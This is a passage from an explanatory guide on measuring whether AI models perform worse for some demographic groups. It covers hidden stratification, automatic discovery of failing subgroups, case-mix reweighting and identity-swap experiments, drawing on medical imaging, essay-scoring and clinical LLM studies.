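*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the answers 2,012 people in Singapore gave to 214 World Values Survey questions. The models had to predict the most common answer in groups, such as "Chinese, Buddhist", that had at least 30 respondents. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. Seven small open models averaged 38% for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 49% for Chinese people aged 16 to 24. The models generally did better when given young, male, Chinese or Christian personas.

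Tan and colleagues then trained the open models on survey answers from 50 groups and tested them on 48 other demographic combinations. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 62%, and the relative gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups narrowed, but the relative gap in error size widened. Predicting the most common answer also ignores disagreement within a group, so a test set built this way could give a hundred simulated Malay Muslims the same answers.

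The most damaging result for testing by group comes from *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026). It compared eight models, some with extra training, against World Values Survey answers from up to 687 narrow demographic groups. The median accuracy score was 0.83 out of 1 across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of asking. But a baseline that gave every group the same average answers did as well or better in 157 of those combinations.

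Da Silva and colleagues also measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the model's answers. If the model matched the survey on which groups were similar and which were different, the correlation between the two sets of distances would be close to 1. The median correlation was 0.06. Some models exaggerated the differences between groups, but they usually put those differences between the wrong groups.

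A test set of simulated patients can therefore roughly match the overall population and still be useless for comparing groups. If simulated patients with little education act more confused than real ones, the tested model may appear to fail a group that it serves well. If every simulated patient writes clearly and remembers every symptom, a real failure will go undetected. The same caution applies to the patient voices in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, because a language model wrote them.

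Simulated patients are still useful for finding possible failures cheaply, such as a model that gives dangerous advice when someone describes chest pain in slang. Estimating how often such failures occur in a group requires cases from real members of that group.

### Hidden stratification

Even perfect demographic labels will miss a failing group that has no label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019; final version 2020). The term means that the data contain unlabelled subsets of cases on which a model may do much worse.

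Their best-known example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning that if you picked one X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without at random, the model would score the first higher 87% of the time. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. He labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

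About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised patients who were already being treated. The model tended to miss the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

In another test, a radiologist labelled the types of hip fracture in advance. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Labelling in advance can reveal failures only in types that somebody thought of, and looking through errors depends on a person noticing the pattern.

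Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping the cases automatically. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the groups would probably have noticed the difference. But the method didn't separate the important subsets in a collection of bone X-rays.

### Grouping errors automatically

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate method. Suppose a model detects birds in photographs but often calls an empty sky a bird, because most of the birds it saw in training were in the sky. Domino works in three steps:

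1. **Embed.** A separate model, trained on pictures and their captions, turns each photo into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar photos get similar numbers. The same model can embed phrases, so the phrase "blue sky" ends up near photos of blue skies.
2. **Group.** The software sorts photos into groups that look alike and also have similar correct labels and similar predictions. Photos of empty skies that the model called birds tend to end up together.
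3. **Describe.** The software averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common correct label. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what remains, which here might be "sky".

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. The probability that a photo belongs to group j is proportional to

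P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here z is the embedding, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. The software adjusts the groups until they fit all the photos as well as possible. A larger γ makes the errors within each group more uniform but the photos less alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems, each with a known failing group, in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure. Because Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known groups, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden failures.

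In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They formed 15 groups using 22,263 images and measured the model's accuracy for each group on 22,281 others. Accuracy was 61% in the worst of these groups, compared with 80% in the worst group defined by recorded information such as age, race or other illnesses.

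That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The method used the model's predictions to form the groups, and the 61% group consisted almost entirely of images that the model had called positive. Accuracy was 61% because about 61% of those patients had enlarged hearts. The group mixes correct detections with false alarms, and its patients share no clear trait.

Another, more informative group contained an unusually large share of men with a high body mass index. The model caught only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 47% overall. Accuracy in the group was 89% because most of the patients had normal hearts, so an evaluator looking only at accuracy would have missed the failure. Bissoto and colleagues found the connection with weight and sex by checking which recorded traits were unusually common in each group. For some groups, no recorded trait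 gave a clear explanation.

### Versions for language models

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), earlier methods mostly dealt with image classifiers and a few narrow language tasks. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adapts the approach to language models. It collects questions a model got wrong and embeds them by both topic and how the model failed. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups and sets aside errors that don't fit any of them. A language model then reads typical cases from each group and contrasting pairs from its edge, and writes a short description of the failure.

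Whether such methods find the right patterns is less certain. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on known failures. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong at least a third of the time on five types of school maths problem, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors on the maths test. One method showed a language model the errors and asked what they had in common. It came close to recovering the known patterns, but an established method that clustered embeddings did not.

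Asking a person to check some cases may help find failing groups that nobody has named. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, used Llama 3.1 and online comments labelled for toxicity. Their software picked the comments it was least sure about and requested a label for whether each belonged to a given group. With a few hundred labels, it was highly accurate at recognising comments that mentioned women or Christians. But the researchers had defined these groups beforehand, so the result is little evidence that the software can find an unknown group.

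None of these tests looked for groups of users whom a chat model serves badly. To find such groups, an evaluator could cluster a model's errors, then check whether one language, age band or type of illness is unusually common in a cluster. If so, that group is a candidate for a proper test.

### Confirming a group on fresh data

A search for the worst group will always find one, even if the model works equally well for every group. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for each of 40 groups, and the evaluator has 50 cases from each. By chance alone, the lowest score will average about 73%. If the evaluator tests that group again on new cases, its expected score is 85%.

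The worst group can also change from one test to the next. Tomar compared pairs of audits on US census data. The audits in each pair differed only in the random seed, which also affected which records they sampled. The worst-off combination of race and sex was different in 58% of the comparisons.

Correcting for multiple tests helps when the evaluator has a fixed list of groups, but an automatic search may test far more groups than it reports. The safest approach is to write down a definition of the group, then score the group on cases the search didn't use. All cases from the same patient should go on the same side of the split.

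Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much this second check helps. One setup had 115 questions and 41 candidate patterns, such as errors being more common on long questions. They shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern was a coincidence. Their search reported at least one false pattern in 23.0% of the shuffles. When they also required a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on held-out questions, the figure fell to 8.5%.

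But the held-out set has to be large enough. In simulations of the same setup, where each half had about 60 questions, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point gap only 3.8% of the time. The gap had to be about 46 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of trials.

A gap can be real but misdescribed, and testing on fresh data won't correct the description. Suppose being female lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points and being over 65 lowers it by another 5. Older women will then score 10 points lower. That is worse than either attribute alone would predict, but the combination has no extra effect. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reports that many audits would count this as a distinct intersectional bias. In simulated data, the usual test flagged an average of 66.1 false groups per dataset. A test that first added up the separate effects flagged an average of 0.09 and still found 84% of the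 real interactions. Older women in this example do get worse answers, but the fix is to address the effects of age and sex separately.

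## What a gap between groups means, and how matching the cases changes it

Suppose a model judges whether emergency patients need to be admitted to hospital. It is right for 90% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones, whether the patient lives in the city or the countryside. Among city patients, 80% of cases are mild, so the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. Among rural patients, only 40% are mild, perhaps because people who live far from a hospital wait until they are very ill. The model's accuracy for them is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%.

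Rural patients get more wrong answers, but the 8-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of cases. It disappears if the evaluator matches the cases, either by comparing patients of equal severity or by reweighting both groups to the same mix.

The mix of cases can also hide a gap. Suppose another model is right for 90% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones among English speakers, but only 84% and 60% among Spanish speakers. Half of the English speakers' cases are mild, compared with five in six of the Spanish speakers' cases. The model scores 80% for both groups, even though it is worse for Spanish speakers at each level of severity. If half of the Spanish speakers' cases were mild too, it would score 72% for them.

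### Similar totals in essay scoring

Something close to this happened when Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3 model to mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for speakers of other languages. Human raters had already put each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model chose the same band for 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays, but the results within each band were very different:

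| | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers: share of essays | 1.4% | 37.5% | 61.2% |
| German speakers: model agreed | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese speakers: share of essays | 21.2% | 61.7% | 17.1% |
| Japanese speakers: model agreed | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

Reweighting both groups to match the mix of all 12,100 essays gives 66% for German speakers and 75% for Japanese speakers, which widens the gap from under 3 points to about 8. Much of the increase depends on the 15 low-band essays by German speakers, of which the model got three right. Without the low band, the matched scores are 72% and 76%.

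The model's accuracy is higher for Japanese speakers even after matching, but its errors on their best essays all lowered their marks. In every band, the model gave speakers of European languages higher marks than speakers of East Asian languages, by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, with or without matching.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

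Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when a difference in the mix of cases can explain a gap. They describe each case by its features X, such as age and symptoms, its correct answer or outcome Y, and the person's group A. They then distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ:

| Type | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
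|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | The chance of the outcome, given the features | One group has more people with diabetes, but people of the same age and diabetes status have the same risk of a heart attack. |
| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome, given the features | How common each set of features is | The groups have the same ages and blood pressures, but fewer people in one can afford medicine, so more of them have heart attacks. |
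| Label shift | How common the outcome is | How the outcome shows in the features | Strokes are more common in one group, but look the same on a brain scan. |
| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows in the features | How common the outcome is | Heart attacks are equally common in both groups, but cause chest pain less often in one. |

Covariate and outcome shift apply when the features help cause the outcome, as in most predictions of future illness. Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome causes the features, as when a stroke leaves marks on a scan. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

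The diabetes and stroke examples are based on van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), which compares clinics instead of demographic groups. A diabetes clinic sees more high-risk patients than a family doctor does, and a specialist stroke centre sees more strokes than a general hospital.

Label shift can also complicate an identity swap, because changing a patient's sex can change the most likely diagnosis. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* excluded 44 of its 330 cases because they involved diseases much more common in one sex. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the result doesn't cover those diseases.

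### Why the best possible model can still have a gap

Suppose 10% of the mild cases in the city and rural example need admission, and 70% of the severe ones do. If the model knows only severity, the most accurate rule is to send every mild case home and admit every severe one. This rule is right for 90% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones, so the best possible accuracy is 86% for city patients and 78% for rural patients. Accuracy is lower for rural patients because more of them have a risk closer to 50%, where any prediction is wrong more often.

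The model looks worse for rural patients when judged by accuracy, but the gap reverses when we measure the share of patients needing admission that it catches. It catches 91% of these patients in the countryside and 64% in the city, even though it follows the same rule for everyone, because more of the city patients who need admission have seemingly mild cases.

Pfohl and colleagues show that even with unlimited, representative data, the best possible predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups under any of the four types of shift. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor target in itself, and an evaluator could reach it by making the model worse for city patients.

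According to van Amsterdam, a change in how common a disease is should affect a diagnostic model's calibration, but not how well the model separates people who have the disease from people who don't. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease. When a model predicts future illness, a change in patients' features should affect how well it separates people who will become ill from people who won't, but not its calibration.

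He checked half of this theory against 1,170 retests of heart disease models in new places. The change in how well a model separated patients varied about eight times as much for models that predicted future illness as for diagnostic models. But only 16 of the retests involved diagnostic models, and other reviews have found that the sensitivity of diagnostic models varies with how common the disease is. The theory helps in choosing which measures to compare, but a gap in a supposedly stable measure doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

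### What matching can explain

An evaluator can match on the features, the outcome or the model's own risk score. This table lists what fully explains a gap for the best possible model in each situation, according to Pfohl and colleagues:

| How the groups differ | Model not told the group | Model told the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features or risk score | Features or risk score |
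| Label shift | Outcome | Risk score |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a combination | None of the three | Risk score |

Matching on features works under covariate shift because people with the same features have the same risk in either group. Under outcome shift, their risk depends on the group, so a model that doesn't use group as an input can't predict the right risk for both groups.

Under label shift, a stroke looks the same on a scan in either group, so a model given only the scan detects the same share of strokes in both. If the model is also given the patient's group, it should assign a higher risk score to the same scan when the patient is from the group where strokes are more common. Matching on the outcome then no longer removes the gap.

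The risk score works in all these cases if the model knows the group and makes the best possible predictions. In each group, exactly 30% of people with a risk score of 30% have the outcome, so the model's error rate at that score is the same for both. Any difference in the overall error rates arises because one group has a larger share of people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

### The weighted comparison

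To measure how much of a gap the mix explains, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's score with the score that the whole test population would get if it had that group's mix of cases. For a test set, the formulas are:

M_a = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = P(A = a | V = vᵢ)

T_a = (average of m in group a) − M_a

Here a is the group and V is what the evaluator matches on, such as severity. For case i, vᵢ is the value of V, and mᵢ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight wᵢ is the probability that a case with that value of V comes from group a. M_a is the reweighted score of the whole population, and T_a is the part of the group's difference that V doesn't explain.

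Take a test set with 1,000 city patients and 1,000 rural patients. It has 1,200 mild cases, 400 of them rural, so each mild case gets a weight of 1/3. It has 800 severe cases, 600 of them rural, so each severe case gets a weight of 3/4. The weights add up to 400 for mild cases and 600 for severe ones, which is the rural mix. This gives

M_rural = (400 × 90% + 600 × 70%) ÷ 1,000 = 78%

Rural patients also score 78%, so T_rural is zero and severity explains the whole gap.

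With equal numbers in each language group, M for the Spanish speakers is 83.1% and their actual score is 80%, so T is −3.1 points. This gap is smaller than the one between the two language groups because Spanish speakers make up half of the population they are compared with. English speakers alone would score 86.7% with the Spanish speakers' mix, a gap of 6.7 points. With an even mix, the gap between the two groups is 8 points. A matched gap therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the comparison group and the mix.

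Comparing two groups directly can give a few cases very large weights. If a type of case includes 98 English speakers and two Spanish speakers, reweighting the Spanish speakers to the English speakers' mix makes each of those two count 49 times as much as a case from an evenly split type. The formula above avoids this because its weights can never exceed 1.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by reweighting both groups to a shared mix that gives more weight to the types of case common in both. If a type of case makes up a share p of one group and q of the other, its share of the new mix is proportional to pq ÷ (p + q). For the English and Spanish speakers, 71% of the cases in the new mix are mild.

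Their method then splits a gap into three parts. Going from the English speakers' 80% to the Spanish speakers' 80%, the parts are:

- **A change from the English speakers' mix to the shared one.** English speakers would score 84.3% on the shared mix, a gain of 4.3 points.
- **A difference between groups on the same cases.** Spanish speakers would score 77.1% on the shared mix, 7.1 points less.
- **A change from the shared mix to the Spanish speakers' own.** This brings them back to 80%, a gain of 2.9 points.

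The three parts cancel out, apart from rounding, so the raw gap is zero. Cai and colleagues designed the method to explain why models do worse on new data than on their training data. In that setting, a large loss in the third part means the model does badly on types of case that were rare or absent in training.

### Simulations, census data and chest X-rays

Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, training models on 50,000 simulated people and testing them on 20,000 others in each of seven settings. The results generally agreed with the theory. For models without group membership as an input, matching on features explained the gap in prediction error under covariate shift, and also when the features almost identified the group. Matching on the outcome explained the gap only for these models, and only under label shift. Adding group membership as an input generally improved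 predictions whenever the theory implied it should.

They also used California census records from 2013 to 2018 to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 and whether a person under 65 with a low income had public health insurance. The share earning more than $50,000 was 50% among white people and 20% among Hispanic people. Features such as occupation, education and working hours explained more of the gaps in prediction error for income than the available features did for insurance.

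In the insurance data, people with the same recorded features still differed by race in how likely they were to be enrolled. Adding race as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group. This test shows that matching on a long list of features can leave a real gap unexplained. It can't confirm the theory as the simulations did, because nobody knows the true causes behind census data.

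Results from medical imaging are similarly mixed. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested models on two large collections of chest X-rays. In one, MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly labelled 25% of Black patients' abnormal scans "no finding", compared with 19% for white patients. When the researchers resampled the test set to balance race, age and how common each disease was, the figures became 21% and 20%, so differences in the makeup of the test set explained most of the gap.

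Matching the cases did not remove the gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The model detected 79% of cases in Black patients and 84% in white patients before matching, and 80% and 85% afterwards. The cause could be the model, or a difference between the patients that nobody recorded.

The researchers also tested a model trained on the other collection, where the mix of patients was quite different. It again labelled 25% of Black patients' abnormal scans "no finding", compared with 19% of white patients' abnormal scans. This is further evidence that the makeup of the test set caused much of the gap.

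### Matching to the population that will use the model

Evaluators can also reweight a test set to predict how a model will do in a particular place. Suppose the city and rural test set had contained equal numbers of mild and severe cases from each group. The model would have scored 80% on both groups, but it would still score 86% and 78% on the hospital's actual patients. To predict the model's score for each group at that hospital, the evaluator should weight the group's results by its own mix of cases there. To check whether the model handles similar cases equally well, the evaluator should give both groups the same mix. Evaluators can also do this by pairing similar patients, as Jarrett and colleagues did with the emergency patients discussed two sections later.

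A prediction for a new hospital depends on how well the categories fit its cases. If "severe" cases there are sicker than those in the test set, the model's 70% accuracy may not carry over. Weighting can't make up for a type of case missing from the test set. The evaluator also needs to know the new hospital's mix of cases, which may be hard to find out. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that models did considerably worse on poor-quality images and on patients with other illnesses. It argues that hospitals may not routinely record either, so a change in how common they are could go unnoticed.

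### How selection bias can defeat both comparisons

Reweighting can only use the people in the test set. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on patients whose scans confirmed a stroke. Half of all strokes cause typical symptoms and half cause subtle ones. The model catches 90% of typical strokes in both English and Spanish speakers, but only 70% of subtle ones in English speakers and 30% in Spanish speakers. Its true detection rates are therefore 80% for English speakers and 60% for Spanish speakers.

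Now suppose the hospital has no interpreters, and its doctors order scans for Spanish speakers only when the symptoms are typical. Spanish speakers with subtle strokes never enter the test set. The raw scores are 90% for Spanish speakers and 80% for English speakers, so the model looks better for the group it fails. Matching on symptoms doesn't reveal the failure, because typical strokes are the only kind that appear in both groups, and the model catches 90% of those in each.

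Pfohl and colleagues studied models trained on a selected sample of the population. If selection depends only on people's features or group, the best model that takes group as an input still estimates risk correctly for the full population, provided that every kind of person appears in the sample. This is no longer guaranteed when selection also depends on the outcome.

In one of their simulations, the data included 80% of the people without the outcome, but only half of those with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other. In such data, people whose true risk is 50% would appear to have a 38% risk in the first group and a 24% risk in the second. A model that learned these false risks would look accurate on a test set sampled the same way, and matching on features would make its different treatment of the two groups look justified.

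Where possible, evaluators should therefore check a random sample of the people normally left out, such as patients whom doctors didn't send for a scan.

### When matching hides what an evaluator wants to see

If rural patients arrive sicker because the nearest hospital is two hours away, matching on severity removes part of their disadvantage from the comparison. Matching is reasonable for testing whether the model handles equally sick patients equally well, but misleading for testing whether rural people get worse advice, because their actual cases are more severe.

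The same problem is worse when evaluators match cases on how people write. If a model misunderstands people who write in a second language, matching on how clear their messages are could hide the failure the evaluators were looking for.

*Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items* (2021) gives the usual statistical advice to avoid matching on anything that group membership causes. For example, a study of children with a developmental disorder shouldn't match them with other children on language ability if the disorder affects language. This is a good warning but too strict as a rule for testing models, because it would often forbid matching on illness severity, which can depend partly on where people live or how much money they have. Evaluators who match on severity should say so and keep the unmatched results.

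*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes matching on risk alone when measuring treatment differences in real records. The evaluator estimates each person's risk from all the available information, including race and gender, then compares decisions for people at equal risk. Suppose a model recommends fewer scans for uninsured patients, who are disproportionately Black. If the evaluator matched patients on insurance, the racial gap would look smaller, even though lacking insurance doesn't make a scan less necessary. Matching on the need for a scan would leave the gap visible.

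### Poor models and real differences

A matched gap of zero doesn't mean a model is as good as it could be. Suppose a model gets 70% of severe cases right because it saw few of them in training, and a better model would get 85%. The better model would score 89% for city patients and 87% for rural patients, shrinking the raw gap from 8 points to 2. The matched gap is zero for both models, so it would not show that poor training on severe cases hurts rural patients most.

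Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, even a terrible model that doesn't take group as an input will show no gap after matching on features. Matching on the risk score also misses some badly fitted models.

One way to look for poor training is to vary the amount of training data from a group. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained models to mark middle-school science answers and checked whether the gap between English learners and other students was larger or smaller in the models' marks than in human marks. They found no bias or distortion with about 30,000 or 1,000 English learners' answers in the training data, but possible problems with about 200. A gap that shrinks when the training data includes more examples from a group is probably due to poor training. The comparison with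 human marks assumes that the human markers were fair.

The number of training examples doesn't explain why the model favoured speakers of European languages when it marked the TOEFL essays. Gayed found that the training data contained 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model gave Korean speakers lower marks than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher ones.

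This leaves two explanations. The model may react unfairly to the way Korean or Japanese speakers write in English, or the essays may differ in quality within a band. The medium band covers every human score from 2.5 to 3.5. If German speakers' medium essays are mostly near the top of that range and Japanese speakers' near the bottom, some of the difference in marks is deserved. The original human scores could help settle this, but the public dataset contains only the bands.

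### Open-ended answers

The theory assumes that each case has a yes-or-no outcome and that the test set records it correctly. If doctors missed more heart attacks in women, the test set will contain their mistakes even after matching, and a model that repeats those mistakes will look accurate for women.

The weighted formula also works for open-ended questions, because m can be any score for an individual answer, such as a doctor's grade from 0 to 1. But the results about which variables explain a gap may not hold for graded advice.

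Deciding what to match on is also harder with chats. No two conversations are the same, so the evaluator has to match on a summary, such as topic and severity. If the summary is detailed enough to include signs of someone's group, such as dialect, there may be almost no similar conversations from the other group to compare. Pfohl and colleagues found that when features almost completely separate the groups, matching on them appears to explain any gap, whatever its true cause.

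For chat models, it is best to match cases on a few things that clearly affect difficulty, such as the medical condition and its severity, and to treat any remaining gap between groups as a reason to investigate.

### Why reports should give both gaps

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using matched comparisons alongside ordinary scores for each group. The raw scores show how often the model fails on each group's actual cases, and the matched scores help the developer decide what to fix. In the city and rural example, the 8-point gap disappears when the cases are matched, which suggests working on severe cases. That would help rural patients most. For the Spanish speakers, an 8-point gap appears only after matching, which suggests checking how the model handles Spanish.

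A report should include confidence intervals, as any comparison should, and say what the evaluator matched on and why, which mix of case types they used, and how many cases from each group had a counterpart in the other. It should also give the scores for each type of case so that readers can apply a different mix.

If a report on the chest X-ray model left out the raw scores and gave only the matched error rates of 21% and 20%, the model would look almost equally safe for Black and white patients. But in the original test set, it labelled a quarter of Black patients' abnormal scans "no finding".

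## Experiments that change only how a person is described

In an identity swap, the evaluator gives a model the same case twice and changes only the person's stated identity. Nothing else differs between the two versions, whereas matched cases can still differ in ways that nobody recorded. If the model's answers differ consistently between versions, the changed words caused the difference.

### How an identity swap works

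Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model treats rich and poor patients differently. The test has five steps:

1. Write a case, or take one from a medical record, and remove anything that hints at income.
2. Make a "high-income" version and a "low-income" version, plus a control version that doesn't mention income.
3. Give each version to the model several times, always in a new conversation, because models can answer the same prompt differently.
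4. Compare the model's usual answers to the two versions of each case.
5. Report the flip rate, which is the share of cases where the decision changed, and the direction of the changes.

With 200 emergency cases and the question "Does this patient need a scan?", the results might look like this:

| | Low-income version: scan | Low-income version: no scan |
|---|---|---|
| **High-income version: scan** | 110 | 24 |
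| **High-income version: no scan** | 8 | 58 |

The decision changed in 24 + 8 = 32 cases, a flip rate of 16%. The model ordered scans for 67% of the high-income patients and 59% of the low-income ones.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the direction. It uses only the 32 discordant pairs, meaning the cases where the two answers differ. If income made no difference, each of these would be like a coin toss, and about 16 would go each way. The test statistic is

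(24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 8.0

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 8.0 gives a p-value of about 0.005. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 67% with 59% as if they came from separate sets of patients would get a p-value of about 0.10 and might miss the difference.

If the 32 flips had split 16 each way, the two groups would have had the same scan rate, but the flip rate would still be 16%. Income might push the answer in opposite directions in different cases, or the model might be inconsistent. The evaluator can check for inconsistency by giving the model the same version of each case twice. If the answer flips in 15% of cases even when the prompts are identical, a flip rate of 16% is almost no evidence that income affects the answer.

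### Early tests of GPT-4

GPT-4's ratings were inconsistent in one of the first studies of this kind. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023) used 45 short cases with three urgency levels. GPT-4 rated 30 correctly when the prompt didn't mention race, 30 when the patient was white or Asian, and 28 when the patient was Black or Hispanic. But across three identical runs of the original prompts, its urgency rating varied in nine of the 45 cases.

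The conclusion that GPT-4's performance did not vary by race is stronger than 45 cases can support. McNemar's test can't reach the 5% level if fewer than six answers switch between right and wrong when the patient's described race changes, even if they all switch in the same direction. GPT-4 was right in all 15 emergencies when the patient was described as Asian or Hispanic, but in only 11 when the patient was described as Black. A difference of four cases could easily be chance (p = 0.125), but a gap that size would be alarming if it held up in a larger test.

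Zack and colleagues (2024) did find a difference. GPT-4 was less likely to recommend advanced imaging when the same case described a Black patient.

### The nine-model study of emergency care

The Mount Sinai experiment mentioned in the first section is far larger. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used 500 real and 500 synthetic cases with 31 identities and a control, according to TechTarget, and produced more than 1.7 million answers.

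Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier round in more detail in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases, and two physicians reviewed 200 of them. Each case had a control version and 23 versions with a label such as "Black", "unhoused", "high-income" or "bisexual". They tested GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. Each of the nine models answered four questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

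For each model and question, the researchers measured how far the average answer for each identity was from the control, ignoring direction, and then averaged across identities:

| Question | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| How much testing does the patient need? | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Should the patient go home, stay for observation or be admitted? | 1.0% | 2.4% |
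| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 2.2% | 25.0% |

The effects on urgency were small. Across the nine models, the labels "Black", "Native American", "unhoused" and "transgender" each led to fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. Models were also more likely to recommend admission for Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, unhoused and transgender patients, and less likely to recommend it for students and middle-income patients. They recommended advanced testing more often for high-income patients than for the control, and less often for low-income patients.

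Some of the smallest differences may be noise, because Omar and colleagues ran each prompt only once. If 5% of a model's yes-or-no answers changed at random between two runs of the same 500 cases, the share of yes answers would shift by about 0.8 points on average. That is as large as several of the scores in the first three rows.

Describing a patient as gay, bisexual, transgender or unhoused raised the rate of recommended mental health assessments by up to 32 per 100 patients, an increase that random variation can't explain. In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended no mental health assessment for the control patient but recommended one when the patient was described as bisexual, gay or transgender. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for an assessment.

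The models also changed their answer to the back pain case when the patient was described as heterosexual. Some of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexual orientation at all, which is unusual in a note about a back injury. But that can't explain all of it, because LGBTQIA+ patients still received far more of these recommendations than heterosexual patients did.

The researchers then challenged GPT-4o about 40 of its changed answers. It had cited the patient's identity as a reason for 30 of them, and it reversed 20 of those but only four of the other ten. This is weak evidence that prompting fixes the problem, since chat models often change an answer when a user objects, whether or not the answer was wrong.

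The final study found the same general pattern. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the pattern appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, all nine models are now old, and the 2024 round did not test combinations of identities, such as Black and unhoused.

### Eating disorders

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested combinations of demographic traits. They wrote 1,152 short descriptions of patients, each starting with the person's gender, race, age group, income, level of English and whether they lived in a city. Half described clear anorexia and half were ambiguous. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral each had to reply with a single diagnosis.

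In the clear cases, the models nearly always chose anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 25% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients and 25% of white patients. Low-income patients were less likely than high-income patients to be diagnosed with anorexia (20% compared with 27%).

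A diagnosis of depression was about 2.5 times as common for Black patients as for white patients. The paper describes it as over six times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.09).

The results are much stranger when broken down by both race and gender. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in a white woman in any of 720 answers. The overall rate for white patients therefore comes entirely from men, about half of whom got the diagnosis. Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that white men had. These figures imply that the models diagnosed depression in roughly nine out of ten Black women.

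McCalla and colleagues suggest that models combine stereotypes about race and gender. That is possible, but it would be surprising if stereotypes led ten models that often disagreed to agree so completely about white women. A mistake in assembling the vignettes could produce the same pattern. The ambiguous passages quoted in the paper differ in important ways. One patient worries about gaining weight, while another denies any preoccupation with it. The researchers state that the clinical text was identical within every matched pair, and they have published all the vignettes, so others can check.

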